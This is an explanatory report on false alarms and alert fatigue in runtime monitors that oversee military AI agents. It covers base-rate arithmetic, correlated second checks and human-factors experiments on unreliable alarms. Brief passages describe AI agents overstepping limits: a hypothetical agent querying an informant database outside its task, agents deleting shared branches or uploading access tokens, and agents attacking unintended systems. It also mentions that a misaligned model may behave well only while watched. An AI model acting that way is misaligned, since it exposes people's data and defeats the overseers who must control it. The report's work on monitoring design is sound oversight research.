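# False Alarms and Alert Fatigue in Runtime Monitors for Military AI

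## What a runtime monitor does when military AI misbehaves

A runtime monitor is software, or a person, that checks an AI system's actions while it is in use and raises an alarm when one seems to break the system's instructions or limits. Armed forces have begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps they choose themselves, to search intelligence and prepare decisions. A monitor can catch some of what goes wrong with these agents, but it also raises false alarms. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. People who get many false alarms may respond slowly, approve actions out of habit or switch the monitor off. This decline in attention and response is usually called alert fatigue.

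In a hypothetical case, an AI agent in a headquarters is searching for a mobile rocket launcher that has just fired on a friendly outpost. The agent reads surveillance reports, compares them with maps and drafts a short list of target options for the commander. Halfway through, it opens a database of local informants' names, which is outside its task, and a monitor flags the query. The duty officer sees one line of text and has about two minutes to decide whether to stop the agent, because after that the launcher will probably have moved. Stopping the agent may let the launcher get away and fire again, but letting it run may put the names in a document that dozens of people will read.

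The setting is close to announced plans. The US Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that scan intelligence systems and give commanders options within seconds, though they do not select or strike targets themselves.

### What a monitor can watch

The simplest thing for a monitor to watch is the agent's actions, such as its database queries, commands, file transfers and messages. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind that the AI company Anthropic built for Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier (here, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action) reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They also removed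 the results that the agent's tools return, because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. The classifier therefore lacks some context, so if the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, it cannot tell whether the agent found the number or made it up. In the invented case, a monitor like this would receive the query to the informant database but not the surveillance report that prompted it.

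Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews both reasoning and actions. The duty officer might then learn that the agent was trying to check whether a sighting came from a trustworthy source. That would help a good deal if the written reasoning accurately reflects what drove the action, but nobody can assume it does. Anthropic treats monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. A rule about actions can still catch a model that conceals its intentions, and a monitor of reasoning may catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless.

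Some checks compare a measured quantity with a fixed limit, so they need no interpretation of language. For example, a monitor can compare a drone's position with the edge of its permitted area, or the age of a sensor reading with a maximum age. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes several such measures for military agents. One is the time since the agent last synchronised its state with the operator. Another is a running total of irreversibility. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent pauses for fresh authorisation when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. These limits are quick to check, but they cover only what someone thought to measure, and someone still has to choose the irreversibility scores.

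### What can follow an alarm, and who waits

The mildest response is to write a log entry. This delays nobody, but nobody intervenes either, so if the agent really has done harm, the people it harmed suffer from the late discovery. Messaging an officer also leaves the agent running and takes some of the officer's attention. Similarly, for some requests from software developers, OpenAI's monitor can alert the developers' systems but does not stop the agent.

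When a monitor requests approval, the agent and everyone who needs its output must wait for a person to respond. In the invented case, that includes the commander and the outpost under fire that depends on the commander. A block refuses only one action and leaves the agent free to try another approach. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction not to work around it, so a false alarm usually leads to only a single retry. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a person has to approve actions by hand after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

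A halt stops the whole task, and restarting it takes more work, if that is possible. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, after a pause the user can review the findings and may be able to let the agent continue, but nobody can resume an ended conversation, and sometimes the user gets no detailed explanation for why it ended.

Much depends on whether the monitor checks an action before or after the agent takes it. OpenAI's monitor works asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for its verdict. This avoids delay, but the action may be complete by the time the alarm arrives, and stopping the agent does not undo it. The duty officer could halt the agent at once and still find the informants' names in a saved draft. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. *Regulating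 AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents that run at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

Someone must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers within the two minutes. OpenAI advises users to leave a task stopped if they cannot tell whether it should continue. When Claude Code runs with no person available to ask, it ends the process after too many blocked actions. Both defaults seem sensible for office and programming work, where stopping a task mostly causes delay.

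### False alarms and misses

Misbehaviour here means any action by the AI system that its instructions or limits do not allow, whatever the cause. An alarm, also called a flag or an alert, is any signal from a monitor that an action may be misbehaviour. Four outcomes are possible.

| | The action was acceptable | The action was misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm: the agent had permission to check informants, and the officer loses two minutes | True alarm: the agent had no permission, and the officer has a chance to stop it |
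| **No alarm** | Correct silence: the agent reads a report it may read, and nobody is disturbed | Miss: the names go into the target list and nobody notices |

A fault in the monitor itself can also produce a false alarm. The false-alarm rate, which engineers often call the false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that raise an alarm. The false-negative rate is the share of misbehaviour that raises no alarm. Both rates depend on the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also causes more false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on both rates and on how often misbehaviour occurs.

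To put an event in the right cell of the table, somebody must know what the agent had permission to do, and instructions are often vague on that point. OpenAI cautions that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a piece of work has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Similarly, an order to find a launcher does not make clear whether the agent may access the informant database. If the officer lets the action proceed despite the alarm, that is an override, and whether it was a good decision may stay unclear until someone asks the commander what the order was meant to cover.

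### Mistakes, excess of initiative and aims of the model's own

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page the agent reads. Or the model may be misaligned, which typically means it pursues a goal of its own.

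Overeager misbehavior can look ordinary. In the company's incident log, one agent deleted branches of a shared code store after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The informant query could easily be another example, in which the agent used access it already had to get a better answer. Armed forces have long worried about innocent causes. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors alongside enemy cyber attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when it came out.

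It is harder to say how often the last of Anthropic's four causes, a misaligned model, occurs. Anthropic wrote in its account of the Claude Code monitor that it was not then seeing misaligned models in practice. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article on hacking agents planned for the US Army, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. That is serious misbehaviour, but it does not establish the cause, since an agent can also attack the wrong computer because it is overeager to finish its assignment.

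Blocking the action is the right first response to all four causes, but what should happen next depends on the cause. After a mistake, the officer can correct the agent and carry on. If an enemy planted the instruction, every other agent that read the same file is suspect. If the model has aims of its own, its explanation of the query deserves very little trust, and it may behave well as long as it expects someone to be watching.

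Harm can also occur when no AI system misbehaves. Defense One (2026), a defence news outlet, describes an accidental American strike on a girls' school in Iran, during a campaign whose planners used the Maven targeting software. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Catching that error requires checking the target data. A monitor that checks whether the software followed its instructions could have raised no alert, and by the definitions above that would not count as a miss.

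### Why testing beforehand is not enough

An AI agent's faults are hard to find before it goes into service. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, and testing long sequences thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast older military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, with generative models that do many tasks and change constantly. They add that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy required it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for evaluation.

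Rare faults are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 independent test actions without misbehaving. At the usual 95 percent confidence, this shows only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would misbehave about ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that conditions in service resemble those in the test, and an enemy will try to make them differ.

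The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Testing mainly reduces the probability, while a runtime monitor can limit the consequences if its alarm comes in time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dilemma: supervision close enough to be effective removes the autonomy that people deployed the agent for, while looser supervision does not address failures that build up over many actions. Automatic monitors that call a person only when something looks wrong are an attempted compromise. The person's attention then depends on the quality of the alarms.

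### When stopping is the dangerous choice

In combat, halting an agent over a false alarm can get people killed. If the informant query was innocent and the officer halts the agent, the launcher may fire again and kill people at the outpost. Halting software that directs air defences during an attack carries the same risk. The harm depends largely on what can take over. A headquarters whose analysts can finish the target list by hand loses some minutes, but one that has given up the manual method may lose the whole capability. Letting a misbehaving agent run can also kill people, so neither halting nor continuing is a safe default in general.

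Sahoo proposes restricting the agent in stages, according to the lowest of six measures of human control, each between 0 and 1. Above 0.8, the mission runs normally. As the score falls below that, the agent first faces extra checks, then is limited to reversible actions, then needs explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, it has no autonomy and follows a predefined safe behaviour.

In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept the data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64, which triggers extra checks. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and the system restricts the whole formation to reversible actions. The commander then resets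 that drone's beliefs about the target, and the mission is back to normal by minute 45 without having stopped.

This is a hypothetical example, and it leaves out false alarms, since every fall in the score reflects real trouble. Taking the lowest of six measures should reduce misses, but it also lets one faulty measure restrict eight healthy drones. The recovery is doubtful too. The final score requires the irreversibility measure to be at least 0.86, but it stood at 0.71 at minute 33. Because the irreversibility total can only grow, the measure could not have risen that far unless the commander granted a new budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. Without one, the drones would have stayed under extra checks. Still, the basic idea that a doubtful alarm should disrupt the mission less than a certain one seems right for combat.

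### Alarms about the world and alarms about the machine

A runtime monitor warns that a military's own AI is acting wrongly, while a missile-warning system warns that missiles are coming. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, missile-warning systems reported attacks that were not happening.

The difference matters because it changes whether doubting an alarm is cautious or risky. A missile warning calls for action, possibly irreversible action, so an officer who doubts it and waits is being cautious. A monitor's alarm usually calls for a stop, and a duty officer who doubts it and lets the agent continue is taking the risk that the alarm was meant to prevent. A habit of disbelief that is admirable in a missile-warning bunker could therefore be dangerous at the duty officer's desk, even though both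 officers need independent evidence and enough time to examine it.

In practice, one event can raise both questions. Sahoo's drones had a false picture of the world, and the monitor detected the problem because their confidence in the target had diverged from the commander's. But the monitor's score measures only the size of that disagreement, so it would have fallen just as far if the target had been real and the commander mistaken.

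## Why most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

The duty officer who has two minutes to judge the informant query wants to know how likely the alarm is to be true. That depends on the monitor's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of monitored actions that are misbehaviour.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a command's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 1 action in 100,000 is misbehaviour. The monitor catches 90 percent of misbehaviour and flags 1 percent of acceptable actions. These figures are invented, and the rest of this section uses them. On an average day the agents misbehave 10 times, and the monitor catches 9 of those. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 acceptable actions. So 9 alarms out of roughly 10,009 are true, a precision of 0.09 percent.

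Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are true alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms of either kind. The calculation can be easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given action is misbehaviour are 1 to 99,999. Misbehaviour is 90 times as likely as an acceptable action to set off the monitor (0.9 divided by 0.01), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 1,100. The alarm is still very probably false because the starting odds were so long. Alarms are informative even so, because they narrow the search from a million actions to about ten thousand, which contain nine of the ten bad ones.

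If each alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 330 hours a day. That is a full day's work for about 42 people, or 37 hours of checking for each true alarm.

Better detection would hardly help. A monitor that caught every case would raise 10 true alarms instead of 9, increasing precision from 0.09 to 0.10 percent. The false-alarm rate has to fall instead. Half the alarms are true when b × d equals (1 − b) × f, which here requires a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million, or 1,100 times lower than 1 percent.

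This problem does not show up in tests where misbehaviour is common. On a test set that is half misbehaviour, the same monitor would have a precision of 99 percent. Many test sets have a similar mix. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, pair each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless one, though they sensibly report miss and false-alarm rates, which do not depend on the mix. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. When they recalculated for a 2 percent attack rate, one of their own detectors raised 12 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failed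 agent runs, which was tested on runs that were 87 percent failures. Its precision would be 25 percent at a failure rate of 5 percent, and 6 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent, which is still a thousand times the base rate in the worked example.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the activity it watches. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 percent of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. An agent searching for a rocket launcher probably makes more odd but permitted queries than one that files supply requests, so a false-alarm rate measured on the supply agent would be too low for a monitor watching the other.

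### Adding a second check

One remedy is to pass every alarm through a second automatic check before a person sees it. Suppose this check has the same error rates as the first monitor and errs independently of it. It then passes on 90 percent of the 9 true alarms, or about 8, and 1 percent of the 10,000 false ones, or 100. Precision rises to 7.5 percent and review takes under four hours a day. But the command misses about two cases a day instead of one, because misbehaviour now has to trigger both checks to reach a reviewer.

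This calculation assumes that the two checks produce false alarms independently, but many false alarms have a cause that affects both checks. If the commander approved the informant query by voice, there is no written permission for either monitor to find, so both will flag the query. If 10 percent of the false alarms have shared causes, the second check will also flag all 1,000 of those, along with 1 percent of the other 9,000. About 1,090 false alarms then remain, about eleven times the 100 that would remain if the checks were independent. When two checks have the same false-alarm rate, the shared fraction equals the correlation between their false alarms, so a measured correlation can replace the 10 percent in this example.

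| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 330 |
| Second check, independent | 8 | 100 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| Second check, correlation 0.10 | 8 | 1,090 | 0.7% | 37 |
| Second check, correlation 0.56 | 8 | 5,640 | 0.14% | 190 |
| One monitor, false-alarm rate of 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.6 |

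The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. It isn't clear which of these numbers would carry over to a monitor with rarer errors. If the correlation did, 5,640 false alarms would remain after the second check; if the factor of 7.7 did, about 770 would. Both estimates are far above the 100 expected from independent errors, though judging answers is a different task from watching an agent's actions.

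Adding more checks of the same sort runs into a limit. Under a common formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller models, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, and found them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that panel's correlation of 0.39, the formula gives a limit of about 2.6 independent judges, however many are added.

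A second monitor from another company may still make many of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or underlying architecture, which is a reason to use a different supplier. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, although the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and only small gains from chaining them.

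Separately written versions of ordinary software can also fail together. Knight and Leveson tested such versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. A check that uses different information, such as a log of what the commander has authorised, therefore seems more promising than another model reading the same text. Missile-warning centres compare separate kinds of sensor for much the same reason.

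### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed the same problem in software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site that each day produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

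Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be true. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate, but in one large evaluation, which used background traffic modelled partly on traffic at a US Air Force base, detection fell sharply when the attacks were new.

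Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, as was the assumption that an officer could tolerate half the alarms being false. Nobody had tested that tolerance in security staff, and research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in the device by that point.

An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action or per task, because the choice of unit greatly changes the result. Axelsson, for example, grouped ten log records into one event. Suppose the million actions in the worked example belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and the ten bad actions fall in ten different tasks. The base rate is now 1 task in 1,000. A monitor that judged whole tasks with the same error rates as before would raise 9 true alarms and 100 false ones. This is a much better ratio, but the verdict may come only when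 the task is over. If the monitor instead judges each action separately and its false alarms fall at random, 63 percent of harmless tasks will contain at least one false alarm.

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, judged that false-alarm rates had improved at best tenfold in twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by more. Erbacher considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37 percent of its packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The detector would produce about 440,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, each shift needs nearly 37,000 analysts. This is an extreme case because it treats every flagged packet as a separate investigation, and Erbacher grants that the problem is smaller when alarms are counted by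 session. Still, the calculation shows that a false-alarm rate under 1 percent can produce far more alarms than analysts can examine.

Erbacher also objects to measuring a detector by its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct. In the worked example, the monitor is 99.0 percent accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.999 percent accurate.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes later measures that take the base rate into account. One divides the information alarms give about intrusions by the total uncertainty about intrusions. The monitor in the worked example would score about 0.3 out of 1 on this measure, which is respectable given that 99.9 percent of its alarms are false.

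There is less agreement on what to do about it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which deals with malicious computer commands, argues for accepting more false alarms and employing analysts to sift them rather than risking a missed attack. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* instead recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. In the worked example, a team that could review 100 alarms a day would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting before acting, as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. But the duty officer has little time to wait when a launcher is about to move. The right approach depends on how much harm a miss and a needless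 response would each do.

### When a doubtful alarm deserves a response

Let p be the precision, H the harm averted by responding to a true alarm and C the cost of a needless response. Responding to an alarm averts p × H on average and costs (1 − p) × C. So it pays to respond when

H / C > (1 − p) / p

The worked example has about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, so responding to every alarm makes sense only if the harm averted by responding to a true alarm is more than about 1,100 times the loss from a needless response. With the independent second check, this threshold falls to about 12 times.

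H is only the harm that the response averts. If the agent has already sent the document with the informants' names, halting it may avert little harm, however bad the leak. C also depends on the response. C is almost zero for a log entry, so logging passes the test easily, while a halt may fail it on the same alarm. This gives some support to the graduated responses described earlier.

The harm from a needless halt and the benefit of a justified one both differ between peace and war. Suppose that in a peacetime exercise each needless halt wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time. The 1,100 needless halts for each justified one then waste about 185 hours. Keeping real informants' names out of a widely read document is probably worth that much time, so the command should halt the agent at every alarm. Now suppose the agent is hunting for the launcher in wartime, and each needless halt carries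 a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone at the outpost dies. The 1,100 needless halts would then cause about 1.1 deaths on average, so halting at every alarm is worthwhile only if each justified halt prevents more harm than that. It might, since an enemy who learns the names could kill several people, but these estimates are guesses, and a small error in them could change the answer.

Whether war should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the system. For software that directs air defences during an attack, the harm from a needless halt probably rises most, which favours a higher threshold. For an agent with access to informants' names, the harm from a miss may rise more, in which case the threshold should come down.

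Precision is an average over strong and weak alarms, so setting the threshold requires looking at individual alarms. If the monitor can attach a probability of misbehaviour to each action, then by the same reasoning a response is justified when that probability exceeds C / (C + H). With H at 1,000 times C, this threshold is about 0.1 percent. It rises to 0.5 percent if war multiplies C by ten and H by two, but falls to 0.02 percent if war instead doubles C and multiplies H by ten. An alarm that once justified a halt may therefore no longer do so after C and H change, even if the agent and the monitor stay the same.

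The base rate and the false-alarm rate are unlikely to stay constant, however. Planted instructions would raise the base rate, and if it rose tenfold, the ratio needed for a response would drop from 1,100 to about 110. Unfamiliar work can have the opposite effect by raising the false-alarm rate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools agents were using, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 percent at the same threshold. An enemy may also benefit from false alarms because, as Axelsson notes, staff who are used to them tend to be lax about the next one.

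### Why the base rate is hard to know

Rare events leave little data from which to estimate their rate, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The rule works for n above about 30. The 3 arises because, if the true rate is r, the chance of n operations without the complication is (1 − r) to the power n, which falls to 5 percent when n × r is about 3.

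By the same rule, the 3,000 test actions without misbehaviour in the earlier example could not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the monitor in the worked example would have a precision of about 8 percent, and the harm averted would need to be only 11 times the harm done by a needless response. But the test result is also consistent with a rate of 1 in 10 million, at which the ratio would have to exceed 110,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 actions without misbehaviour, and somebody would have to confirm that each one was clean.

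Tests that produce no false alarms have the same weakness. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports a monitor that raised no alarm on 50 harmless dialogues in each of its case studies. In any one case study, that result still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 6 percent, or 60,000 false alarms a day in the worked example. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which allows a rate of up to about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 false alarms a day. Half the alarms would be true if the false-alarm rate were 9 in a million, but to demonstrate that rate a tester would need roughly 330,000 acceptable actions without an alarm.

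Experience in service helps less than one might hope, because reviewing alarms uncovers only the cases that the monitor caught. The misses are among the actions it did not flag. In the worked example, the monitor misses one case a day among about 990,000 unflagged actions. A team that examined 1,000 of these at random each day would find a miss about once in 990 days, and the command would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

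*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautiously using the upper limit, 3/n, as the base rate can backfire when the number goes into a decision. In the duty officer's case, an inflated base rate makes alarms look more believable than they are, so the rule recommends more halts, and in combat a needless halt can kill. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. The recommended alternative is to start from a best estimate that uses all the available information, state how uncertain it is and carry the whole range through the calculation. For a new military agent, that information might include the records of similar agents in civilian work, but someone would have to judge how far those records apply when an enemy is trying to deceive the agent.

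## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

The rule for when to respond to a doubtful alarm assumes that the duty officer knows how often the alarms are true and acts on that knowledge. In laboratory experiments, people adjust their responses to an alarm's precision, but they often depart from the rule.

### Answering fewer alarms

The best-known way people adjust to unreliable alarms is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make them believe later ones less. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described it in a 1984 book, and later experimenters measured it as slow or missing responses. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of warnings that were true and timed people's responses. According to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek,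 2014), people mostly responded at once when at least 39 percent of the warnings were true, but were clearly slower when only 25 percent were.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people responded to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

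Probability matching is a poor policy when all the alarms look alike and the stakes stay the same, because the same response is then best for every alarm. Suppose 30 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. A person who ignores every alarm is right 70 percent of the time, while a person who matches, answering 30 percent of alarms at random, is right only 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

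Manzey and colleagues looked at individual strategies more closely. In their simulated chemical plant, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Each student worked with alarms of one fixed precision, between 10 and 90 percent, and knew the figure. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so answering alarms raised the expected score only if more than half of them were true. By the second of two 13-minute blocks, the students answered about 16 percent of the alarms at 10 percent precision and nearly all of them at 70 and 90 percent.

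Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was at least as good as any other policy under this scoring, and it left more time for the arithmetic. At 30 percent precision, the students who answered only some alarms responded to 47 percent of them, so they could expect to be right only about half the time. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm.

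That reluctance to ignore alarms might be justified in a headquarters. If responding to a true alarm averts 20 times as much harm as a needless response causes, responding is worthwhile whenever precision is above about 5 percent. Ignoring alarms with 10 percent precision made sense in the simulated plant, but in that case it would be a serious mistake.

### When people can check the alarm

The students in that experiment could not find out whether an alarm was true. Manzey and colleagues then ran the same task with 80 new students, who could find out by opening an image of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic.

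The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block. The others checked nearly every alarm. The students' decisions about alarms were right 98 percent of the time at 10 percent precision but only 87 percent of the time at 90 percent precision, because many students acted on the more reliable alarms without checking them.

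Checking alarms reduced the number of supply orders students completed. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. When Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms. Adding another task did change how the students responded, and earlier work by Bliss and Dunn had also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under a heavier workload.

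This suggests putting the means of checking next to the duty officer's alarm, such as a record of what the commander has authorised. However, the lowest precision in these experiments was 10 percent, over a hundred times that of the monitor in the worked example. Even at eight seconds each, checking that monitor's 10,000 daily false alarms would take 22 hours. It also isn't clear that people who keep checking when nine alarms in ten are false would still check when 1,100 are false for each true one.

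### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

An unreliable monitor can also change what people do while it is silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) proposed that trust in a warning system consists of compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means not acting while it is silent. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. The duty officer complies by stopping the agent after an alarm, and relies on the monitor by leaving the agent alone when there is none.

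In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and misses should weaken only reliance, because they make silence less informative. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's responses follow this pattern.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 30-second trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60 percent of trials, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

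| Alarm | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds when a true alarm sounded | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Errors all misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Errors all false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Sensitivity here measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning guesswork. As expected, misses did not weaken compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond to true alarms, and left them slower and less accurate than students who had no alarm at all.

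The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm even before any alarm sounded, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore weakened both compliance and reliance in this experiment. In an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones with a similar alarm. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the participants' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

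Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false alarms may have been distracting, since that group heard far more alarms than any other. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may reduce trust in the whole system. Or people may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it was small, with about eight students in each group.

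Other results conflict with Dixon's. In the plant simulation without checks, students left unflagged containers alone however many false alarms they had received, as long as silence was right at least 86 percent of the time. When checking was possible, the students with the most false alarms relied on silence the most. The results may differ because Dixon's students only had to glance at a gauge, while checking took Manzey's students eight seconds. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, directly tested whether the two responses are independent, and Manzey and colleagues count that study's findings among those that challenge independence.

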